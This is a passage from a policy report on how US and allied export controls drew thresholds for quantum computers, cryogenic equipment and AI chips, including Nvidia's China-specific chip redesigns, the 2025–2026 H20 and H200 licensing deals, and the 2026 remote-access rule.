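The Bureau treats the qubit count as a sign of engineering progress, since a machine with hundreds of qubits needs better chips, control equipment and readout. It treats the C-NOT error as a measure of the qubits' quality. It argues that the two measures together are more informative than either alone, because a small machine with excellent gates may be easier to scale up than a large one with poor gates.

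The error limit rises with the qubit count because larger machines can tolerate more errors and still correct or reduce them. According to the Bureau, the tolerable error levels off at about 0.01 once a machine has around 2,000 qubits. The surface code stops working at 0.01, though the Bureau does not mention that code here.

This reasoning explains the table's overall pattern but not its last row. If the tolerable error levels off at 0.01, a machine with 2,000 qubits and an error of 0.05 is no step towards error correction, but it still needs a licence. Officials may have assumed that nobody would build such a machine.

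The Bureau did not explain why the table starts at 34 qubits. It justified the entry by saying that a coming generation of machines will have 34 or more qubits at the listed error rates, and that this represents "a high level of technological sophistication". It did not name a use that it feared in its explanation of the entry, not even code-breaking. In the same rule, it justified its controls on metal 3D printers by pointing to parts for aircraft and missiles, and its controls on heat-resistant coatings by pointing to hypersonics.

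### Where the numbers may have come from

Christopher Monroe, who co-founded the quantum computer company IonQ, said he had no idea who had chosen the numbers. He thought the aim might be to restrict machines that ordinary computers cannot simulate. The simplest way to simulate a quantum computer is to store every amplitude, which usually takes 16 bytes each. For 34 qubits that is 2³⁴ × 16 bytes, or about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. Each further qubit doubles the figure:

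- 45 qubits take about 560 terabytes, and researchers simulated that many on a supercomputer in 2017.
- 60 qubits take about 18 exabytes, more than any computer has.

A government that wanted to control only quantum computers that classical computers can't simulate would have started at about 50 qubits, not 34. The lower threshold may reflect what an ordinary research group can simulate without a supercomputer, but that is a less obvious reason for an export control.

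Simulation also doesn't explain the rows for larger machines. A 34-qubit machine at its error limit could run about 600 rounds of gates, on average, before making a mistake, so its owner could use it without error correction. A 1,100-qubit machine at its limit makes about three mistakes in every round, so without error correction its output would soon be noise. The lower half of the table makes sense only as a measure of progress towards error correction, as the Bureau says.

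Another possibility is that governments have a detailed analysis that they won't publish. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* reports that the French embassy told *New Scientist* the matching limits came from several years of negotiations under the Wassenaar Arrangement. British officials said that explaining the numbers would be a national security risk, according to 3dtested's *mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*. But Russia is a member of the Arrangement, so its officials were probably entitled to see the proposals. If so, the secrecy would mainly have kept the reasoning from the public, physicists who could have checked it, and China, which is not a member.

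The American timetable also suggests that the numbers were set through diplomacy. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department had a draft quantum entry in 2021 but held it back, reportedly because departments could not coordinate and acting alone might have hurt American companies. It published the entry in 2024, with the same rows as its partners' entries.

Nguyen argues that lawmakers responded to stories about quantum computers and not to the machines, which were still laboratory prototypes. She borrows the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a vision of the future that many people share and act on. In the hopeful version, quantum computers find new materials that help to solve climate change and cure cancer. In the frightening version, they break all encryption on a single "Q-Day". As evidence that these visions influenced lawmakers, she notes that the recent rules cover quantum computers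 but not quantum sensors or quantum communication, which people imagine less vividly.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The Wassenaar lists already had entries for quantum cryptography and for sensitive magnetometers and gravity meters, so some of those technologies did not need a new rule. The match between the table and the theory of error correction also shows that someone with technical knowledge worked on the table. But Nguyen's argument may still explain the timing. Officials can use the theory to rank machines by progress, but it doesn't establish that they should have acted in 2023, when nobody had a useful machine.

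### Testing the table on real machines

The leading machines of 2025 were mostly below the limits. These are their makers' own figures:

| Machine | Qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit for that size | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuchongzhi 3.0, University of Science and Technology of China | 105 | 0.0038 | 0.001 | No |
| Heron, third version, IBM | 156 | Slightly above 0.001 | 0.001 | No |
| Helios, Quantinuum | 98 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | No |
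| IonQ's planned machine for 2026 | 256 | 0.0001 in a laboratory test | 0.002 | Yes, if built as planned |

IBM reported that 57 of the 176 linked pairs of qubits on its best Heron chip had error rates below 0.001, the rule's limit. Most pairs were above the limit, so the average probably was too. A modest improvement would make the chip subject to the rule.

The error limit changes sharply from one row to the next. Helios's error is about eight times too high for the 34–99 row, but low enough for the next one. If Quantinuum added two qubits of the same quality, the machine would need a licence, even though its capabilities would hardly change. A company near the threshold could also sell a 100-qubit machine with one qubit switched off to avoid needing a licence.

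In October 2025 IonQ reported C-NOT-type gates with an error of about 0.0001 and said it would use the same method in its planned 256-qubit machine. The controls would cover that machine even if its error were 20 times as high. The first commercial quantum computers that need a licence may therefore arrive much sooner than one would expect from the 2,000-qubit figure.

The controls also cover work on machines that do not exist yet. The related entries include chips and control equipment specially designed for a listed computer, and the technology for developing them. An engineer's design for a chip in a future 2,000-qubit machine can need a licence even though no existing machine needs one.

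### How far is the feared use?

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit key, a standard size, would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Nguyen relies on that figure. But in May 2025 Gidney published a method that needs fewer than one million qubits and less than a week. In February 2026 researchers at Iceberg Quantum, an Australian start-up, published a design that needs fewer than 100,000. All three estimates assume a gate error rate of 0.001.

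The estimate fell about 200-fold in under seven years because theorists found more efficient versions of the algorithm and codes that pack more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. None of the fall came from better hardware. This is a problem for anyone writing a control list, because the level of performance that makes a machine dangerous can drop even when no machine improves.

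Even the lowest of these figures is 50 times the 2,000-qubit limit. With an error rate of 0.001, a 2,000-qubit machine could hold one very reliable logical qubit in a surface code, but Gidney's method needs more than a thousand logical qubits. Other uses may be even further away. Some chemistry calculations might take a century with two million qubits, according to a *Nature* article that Nguyen cites.

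The 2,000-qubit limit is reasonable by the test that Goodman and his colleagues proposed for supercomputers, because it is above what China could build in 2025 and below what a code-breaker needs. The 34-qubit row is harder to defend, because a server can reproduce anything a 34-qubit machine does. It can be justified only as an early warning that somebody has learned to make very good gates.

Code-breaking, the feared use, may also become less valuable. In August 2024, a month before the American rule, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for encryption that should resist quantum computers. Once governments and companies have adopted them, a code-breaking machine will be useful mainly against old messages that were intercepted and stored. A control that delays the machine by a few years gives people time to switch to the new encryption, but it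 protects fewer secrets as more of them switch.

### Refrigerators, amplifiers and silicon

Quantum computers depend on equipment that already exists, and the same governments control some of it. Superconducting chips have to operate at about 0.02 kelvin, a fiftieth of a degree above absolute zero. Dilution refrigerators get them that cold by mixing two forms of helium. The Bureau's entry covers systems that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours, as well as a type of pre-cooler that provides at least 1.5 watts of cooling at 4.2 kelvin.

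Officials set the refrigerator limit by looking at what was on the market. Researchers tend to use the smallest systems for basic physics and companies the largest for bigger quantum computers, although the Bureau concedes that the distinction is "not clear-cut". The Finnish company Bluefors sells models rated at around 400 and around 1,000 microwatts, on either side of the limit. This is a much more conventional proxy than a qubit count, because officials could see the products, their buyers and their makers.

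The other items also help engineers to build bigger machines:

- **Amplifiers.** A qubit gives off a very weak signal when a computer reads it. The entry covers amplifiers for use below 1 kelvin that work at 2 to 15 gigahertz and add almost no noise (a noise figure below 0.015 decibels).
- **Cryogenic chips.** Engineers keep the control electronics outside the refrigerator, because ordinary chips fail below about −40 °C and give off heat. Each added qubit therefore needs more cable, which slows the computer and limits its size. Chips that work at 4.5 kelvin or below would remove this barrier, and the Bureau listed them while companies were still developing them.
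- **Wafer probers.** These machines test many qubit devices at very low temperatures, which otherwise takes much longer.
- **Purified silicon and germanium.** Some qubits consist of a single electron's spin, and atoms whose nuclei also have spin disturb them. The entries cover material in which nearly all such atoms have been removed. Suppliers already ship it with a certificate of its isotopes, so customs officers can check it easily.

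A few firms, many of them in Europe, make most of this equipment. *Europe's quantum edge depends on staying connected* (Dugo and Sisto, 2026) reports that the American company Rigetti has to cool its chips in a refrigerator from Bluefors before it can run them. It also names QuantWare in the Netherlands, which makes quantum chips for other companies' machines, and TOPTICA in Germany, which makes precision lasers. According to *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (The Quantum Insider, 2026), analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies found that governments were aiming their controls at these few suppliers instead of the whole supply chain.

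The equipment entries probably matter more in practice than the table, because refusing to sell a refrigerator denies a laboratory something it wants to buy today. The refusal may also give a rival refrigerator maker its first customers.

### Letting researchers stay

The Bureau took a gentler approach to people. Its general licence for Chinese and Russian citizens excludes only people on the government's lists of restricted parties. Each year the employer must report the information a licence application would have contained, and it must tell the Bureau within 30 days if the person leaves. If the Bureau thinks someone's access is a risk, it can require a licence for that person.

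The Bureau's reason was that the United States could not train enough specialists of its own. Companies and universities had told it that a shortage of talent was one of the biggest obstacles to progress, and that jobs abroad were becoming more attractive. The Bureau said a strict rule would have been "devastating" to the field. It also pointed out that quantum computing advances through academic laboratories around the world, so the country that absorbs new ideas fastest has an advantage.

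The same rule treats chip technology more strictly. For the newest transistor designs, the equivalent licence covers Chinese and Russian citizens only if they already had their jobs on 6 September 2024. The Bureau noted that chip know-how is mostly proprietary and companies already guard it closely. Quantum know-how is more often in published papers, so restricting access to it would keep out more talent and protect fewer secrets.

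Companies still found the reporting burdensome. One specialist told the AIP that the outcome was good news compared with what might have happened, but "still a heavy lift" for small companies, which often have no export lawyers. He said that about half of the technical workforce at U.S. quantum companies was foreign, and the largest group was Chinese.

### China's own equipment

In May 2024, four months before it listed quantum computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security blocked most American sales to China's main quantum laboratories. Its *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) covers 37 Chinese organisations. The Bureau listed 22 of them for quantum work, 11 over the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023, and four for supplying drone parts to the military, so Nguyen is wrong to describe all 37 as quantum organisations. The 22 include the University of Science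 and Technology of China, the company Origin Quantum and a maker of cryogenic equipment in Nanjing. The Bureau presumes it will deny licences for exports to all of them, even for items on no control list.

Chinese companies have since offered substitutes for much of this equipment. Wired-Gov's *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* (2025) argues that the controls are speeding up the growth of a local industry, and shows technicians in Hefei assembling a dilution refrigerator in April 2025. In December 2024, Chinese researchers presented Xiaohong, a 504-qubit chip meant mainly to test Chinese-made control systems for large quantum computers.

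The controls could plausibly help Chinese manufacturers, because a laboratory that can no longer buy a Finnish or British refrigerator becomes a guaranteed customer for a Chinese one. But Chinese researchers were working on this equipment before the 2024 rules. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics announced a refrigerator that reached about 0.011 kelvin in June 2021, and Origin Quantum put its 72-qubit Wukong computer into service in January 2024 with its own control system. The United States had put several Chinese quantum organisations on the Entity List in November 2021, which may have encouraged Origin's work but came too late to have started the institute's.

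A photograph of a workshop also does not show whether a Chinese refrigerator is as powerful or reliable as a Finnish one, which determines whether the control has caused a delay. The best evidence on the computers themselves is Zuchongzhi 3.0, which the university in Hefei described in December 2024, seven months after the university was listed. It had as many qubits as Google's Willow chip, announced the same month, and a similar error rate. That suggests the controls had not yet set back China's best team. But the team may have built the machine with equipment it bought earlier, so any effect would appear in later and larger machines.

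### Europe's response

European companies complain about licensing more than about lost Chinese customers. QuIC, their industry association, wants faster licensing decisions and wants the EU to add South Korea to EU001, a general licence that lets exporters ship most listed goods to a few close partners without applying each time. Ivezic (2026) writes in *Quantum Export Controls* that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take. Without that data, nobody outside the companies and licensing offices can tell whether the rules make companies lose orders or mostly add paperwork.

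QuIC has a stronger case when it asks for harmonised controls, a request reported in The Quantum Insider's *QuIC Report*. By October 2024, seven EU countries had listed quantum computers, while exporters in the other 20 had no matching rule. Finland, where Bluefors is based, introduced its controls 15 months after Spain. The Commission's September 2025 update largely solved this problem by adding quantum computers, refrigerators, amplifiers and cryogenic chips to the common EU list.

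On 25 November 2026 the European Commission went beyond export controls and proposed a Quantum Act. Its *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* describes the Act's aims as research, bringing the technology into use, and secure systems and supplies. The Act would identify critical suppliers and components and coordinate the move to quantum-resistant encryption, but it sets no fixed budget, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026). It would also exclude companies under non-EU control from public quantum contracts, according to Stanciuc's *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to approve it.

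The proposal partly addresses a gap in the controls. European Parliament Research's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing published just before the proposal, notes that the EU has little information about its dependence on foreign suppliers, and that its rules on foreign investment and on exports do not cover the same technologies. A foreign buyer might therefore acquire a company whose products it could not import without a licence.

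Dugo and Sisto argue against trying to make every part of a quantum computer inside the EU, because this would spread money and skilled people too thinly and weaken the partnerships that bring European firms customers and expertise. Europe's leverage comes from other countries' need for its refrigerators, lasers and chips, and American companies would have a reason to develop their own if the supply became uncertain.

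## How was the line around AI chips drawn, and why did it keep moving?

Unlike the quantum rules, which covered computers that nobody had built, the chip rules of October 2022 covered products that Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, was already selling to China. Officials could measure the chips' speed, but they did not know how capable the AI models trained on them would become.

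### What officials knew in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began to take effect on 7 October, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It required a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial, and also restricted chipmaking equipment. Its stated aim was to limit China's military modernisation. The Bureau wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to plan military operations, run autonomous weapons, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its own citizens.

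Officials had more evidence for some of these fears than for others. In 2015 the United States put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List over supercomputers that it believed China was using in nuclear explosive activities. Engineers had simulated weapons on supercomputers for decades, so officials already knew that faster chips would help.

The military value of large AI models was a forecast. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security described AI mainly as a way to process and analyse data. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) discussed "large dual-use AI foundation models", general-purpose models that might help with cyberattacks, missile guidance and weapons design, but it mostly described potential uses rather than actual ones. One commenter pointed out that Chinese military systems run mainly on older chips made in China. The Bureau conceded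 that some weapons might not need the newest chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and weapons-design supercomputers did. These examples support controls on supercomputers more than controls on AI.

The Biden administration had adopted a policy that made this uncertainty matter less. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough, and that the United States should seek the largest lead it could get. A government with that aim can restrict fast chips without knowing which of their uses will matter, as long as the other country cannot make the chips itself. The Bureau said it had chosen items that Chinese organisations needed but that China did not manufacture.

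Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a control on shipments from the United States would have missed most of them. The Bureau relied on a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so the rule also stopped Chinese companies from ordering equivalent chips of their own design from Taiwanese factories.

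The Bureau did not use its section 1758 procedure for emerging technologies, because that would have meant publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. It said later that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. It consulted its technical advisory committees but asked for public comments only after publishing the rule. It received 43, covering 78 topics.

### The first threshold

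Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it met both of these limits:

- **Speed.** The number of operations it could perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, was 4,800 or more.
- **Bandwidth.** It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The Bureau later refined the first measure and called it total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by length makes the scores comparable, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. TPP also counts arithmetic on the short numbers that AI developers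 use, which the 2006 measure of computer speed left out.

The scores of real chips follow from Nvidia's published specifications. The A100, on sale since 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its successor, the H100, performs 989.5 trillion and scores 15,832. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for data full of zeros, which the chip can skip, but exporters must use the lower figures.)

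The A100 was 4 percent above the speed limit and, at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly at the bandwidth limit. In August 2022 the government had already told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The officials who wrote the rule probably chose the limits to cover these two chips, which they already wanted to stop.

Regulators limited bandwidth because no single chip can train a large model. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results, and a chip with slow connections spends more time waiting. The limit was also meant to spare fast chips that are used singly, such as those in gaming computers.

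### Chips designed to miss the limit

The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid them by keeping a chip below one. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with its bandwidth cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the same TPP as the original chips. The table compares these chips with two later ones. Performance density, a measure introduced in 2023, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

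| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth between chips (GB/s) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Licence needed under 2022 rule? | Licence needed under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4.0 | No | No |
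| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

The cut in bandwidth slowed Chinese developers less than officials had expected. Suppose each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds on H100s, and the chips spend 10 of those exchanging data. On H800s the exchange takes 22.5 milliseconds and the step takes 112.5, so training takes an eighth longer. Engineers can recover some of that time by arranging the work so the chips exchange less data. A Chinese company with H800s was much better off than one with A100s, which the rule prohibited.

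Within a year, the Bureau reached a similar conclusion, writing that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Officials had been wrong about which feature limited training, but that mistake does not fully explain the A800 and H800. When a published limit restricts sales to a large market, a company will design a product that fits under it, however well regulators understand the technology.

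### Performance density

The Bureau announced its revision on 17 October 2023, due to take effect a month later. The revision dropped the bandwidth limit, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more would need a licence, including the A800 and H800.

A company could still have got around the rule by selling many small chips instead of one large one. If Nvidia had cut an H100 into four equal pieces, each would have had a TPP of about 3,958, below the limit, and a customer could have bought four times as many. The limit on performance density prevents this, because each quarter has the same density as the whole. Only silicon made with modern transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older ones.

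The new limits for data-centre chips going to China were:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 to 5.91 | Notify the Bureau 25 days ahead |
| 1,600 to 4,799 | 3.2 to 5.91 | Notify the Bureau 25 days ahead |

After the notice period, an exporter could ship unless the Bureau objected. Chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres were controlled only if their TPP was 4,800 or more, and those chips could also go to China after the exporter gave notice. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia soon released a version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,707.

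Nvidia also designed a data-centre chip for the new limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, below the limit of 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence or a notice.

The density limit still had an effect. Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, but the H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. A Chinese company would have needed almost 6,700 H20s to match the TPP of 1,000 H100s, plus the buildings and electricity to run them. But the Bureau had stopped limiting bandwidth between chips, so the H20 kept the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second, and Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100 had.

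### From training models to running them

Memory turned out to matter more than the drafters of the 2022 rule had assumed. Developers train a model once, but users then run it millions of times. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read all or much of the model from memory but does fairly little arithmetic.

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can go through the model 48 times a second and produce at most 48 tokens for one user. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and can produce 57. By this measure, the H20 is about a fifth faster, though it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it can then read the weights once and use them for all the requests.

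Running models became more important from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models. These write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so a single question can take thousands of tokens. Developers also began to train models on model output, which made running models part of training them.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. The Bureau's reason was that advanced AI models and supercomputers need this memory. A stack needed a licence if it could transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its area, and every type then in production exceeded that limit. Exporters had to comply by 31 December. The rule covered stacks sold separately, which Chinese chip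 designers needed, but not memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth between chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The government said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, the same fear it had cited in 2022, but it now restricted chips based on features that the 2023 limits had not covered.

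The memory rule and the H20 letter were the changes to the chip controls that most clearly responded to uncertainty about capabilities. TPP is a reasonable proxy for a chip's value in training, the use that most concerned regulators in 2022. They could not have known that running models would matter so much, since the techniques that made it matter did not exist yet. Measuring arithmetic more carefully would not have helped, because the bottleneck for running models was memory. Most of the other changes came from things officials could have foreseen: companies design around limits, buyers look for other routes, and governments trade concessions.

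### Bargaining over the H20 and H200

The H20 ban lasted three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to talks over China's exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China, and said he had asked for 20 percent. The payment was legally doubtful because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge fees for licence applications. The chip's specifications had not changed since April, and the government published no new finding about the chip's capabilities. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it.

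On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much better chip, the H200, and that AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for 25 percent of the sales, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times that of the H20, and much faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials decide case by case instead of presuming denial if the chip has:

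- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The Bureau set these limits to allow the products that Trump had named. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates that the MI325X, which Trump wanted to allow, performs 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 20,800, which is 1 percent below the limit. In 2022, the Bureau had instead set its limit just below the performance of a chip that it wanted to stop.

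The Bureau had learned from the earlier redesigns, though, and applied the new policy only to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company cannot design a chip for China to fit under the limits. The policy also limits memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule did not, as well as TPP. For each product, a company can ship to China no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before the chips go to China. Because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, the testing requirement brings them through American customs, where the government could collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

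The policy covers sales to customers in China, but a Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial. Oddly, this makes it easier to ship an H200 to Shenzhen than to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

The government defended the change as a routine update. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This defense is partly fair, since Nvidia had newer chips with more than twice the H200's TPP by then, and regulators had routinely raised their limits for ordinary computers in the 1990s as the technology improved. But a routine update would not come with a 25 percent payment or raise the limit from the H20's level to nearly nine times that in one step.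 The essay *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* attributes the decision to Nvidia's "relentless lobbying". Trade diplomacy, another factor unrelated to the chips' capabilities, probably mattered as well, since Trump said he had informed President Xi of the decision.

### Chips that go elsewhere

By October 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres outside China. The Bureau therefore extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, although it presumed approval for most customers in those countries. It also applied the requirement to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

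Chips could also be diverted before they left the factory. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC, which had apparently made the chip for Sophgo, a less well-known Chinese designer, stopped supplying that company. Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories to presume that any advanced processor they make is a controlled AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

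Diversion is a problem of knowing the customer, and would have arisen even if everyone had agreed on the chips' value. But it makes technical limits harder to judge, because a well-chosen limit can appear to fail when chips are smuggled.

### Rented computing

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own. It can send its data to a data centre in another country, rent the chips there, and get the trained model back over the internet. In advisory opinions from 2009 and 2011, the Bureau had treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export of the computers, so renting them out did not require a licence.

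One commenter warned the Bureau about this after the 2022 rule. In October 2023 the Bureau replied that it was also concerned and asked the public for ideas, but it took another three years to act. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

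Critics had been pressing the Commerce Department on chip sales when the rule came out, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. One case involved Megaspeed, a data-centre company that reportedly bought $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

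The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

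"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The total covers all the chips in one data centre, or in several that share work over a network. At 15,832 TPP each, about 758 H100s or H200s would reach the limit. That is a little over a third as many chips as the 2,048 H800s on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024.

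This limit restricts training models more than running them. Chips that train one large model together need fast connections, so a company cannot easily split the job among separate data centres. But it can run a copy of a trained model in each of several unconnected centres, with up to 758 H100s in each. The Bureau wanted to restrict both uses, since it wrote that the computing power could be used for "training or running" advanced models.

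The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. The Bureau said that these do not pose the same security threat. Because these systems run on the same chips as other AI models, the exemption depends on data centres knowing what their customers are computing. In 2022, by contrast, officials restricted the chip because they could not tell what people would use it for.

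The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can overcome the 2025 presumption, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

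According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written itself. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked data centres.

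Congress may move the line again. In early December 2026 it was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Members had also introduced separate bills. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location, which would address diversion. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give congressional committees time to review and block chip sales to China, as they can with arms sales, which would limit the President's freedom to bargain. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

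## Have the chip controls held China back or built up its own industry?

Defenders of the chip controls say the controls left China with less computing power in the years when AI models were improving fastest. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Critics say that a ban on American chips gives Chinese chipmakers a home market without their strongest competitor. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, expects the controls to leave China with a stronger chip and AI industry. He thinks earlier American limits on computer chips had the same effect.

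Rising Chinese output is consistent with both accounts. Knowing whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or factory capacity helps show which account is right. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends them customers, which helps a company with idle factories more than one that already sells everything it can make. The second company gains mostly higher prices and more money to invest. The United States has also imposed controls on chipmaking tools and memory, which hold Chinese chipmakers back by limiting what their factories can make.

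Some of the growth would also have happened without the controls. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added a larger second round in 2019. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* notes that in 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Huawei began selling its Ascend AI chips in 2019, the year the United States put it on the Entity List. Beijing did spend more after 2022, including a third round of the chip fund in 2024 that was about as large as the first two together, but nobody can tell how much of the increase the controls prompted.

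### What Chinese factories can make

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, compared Huawei with Nvidia in September 2026. Its figures for 2026 are median estimates, and an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
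| Speed of a leading 2026 chip on 4-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip (TB/s) | 4 | 8 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, best process | 113 million | 224 million |

The table compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, with Nvidia's B300. The 950DT's speed gives it a TPP of 2,000 × 4 = 8,000. That is half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but more than three times that of the H20.

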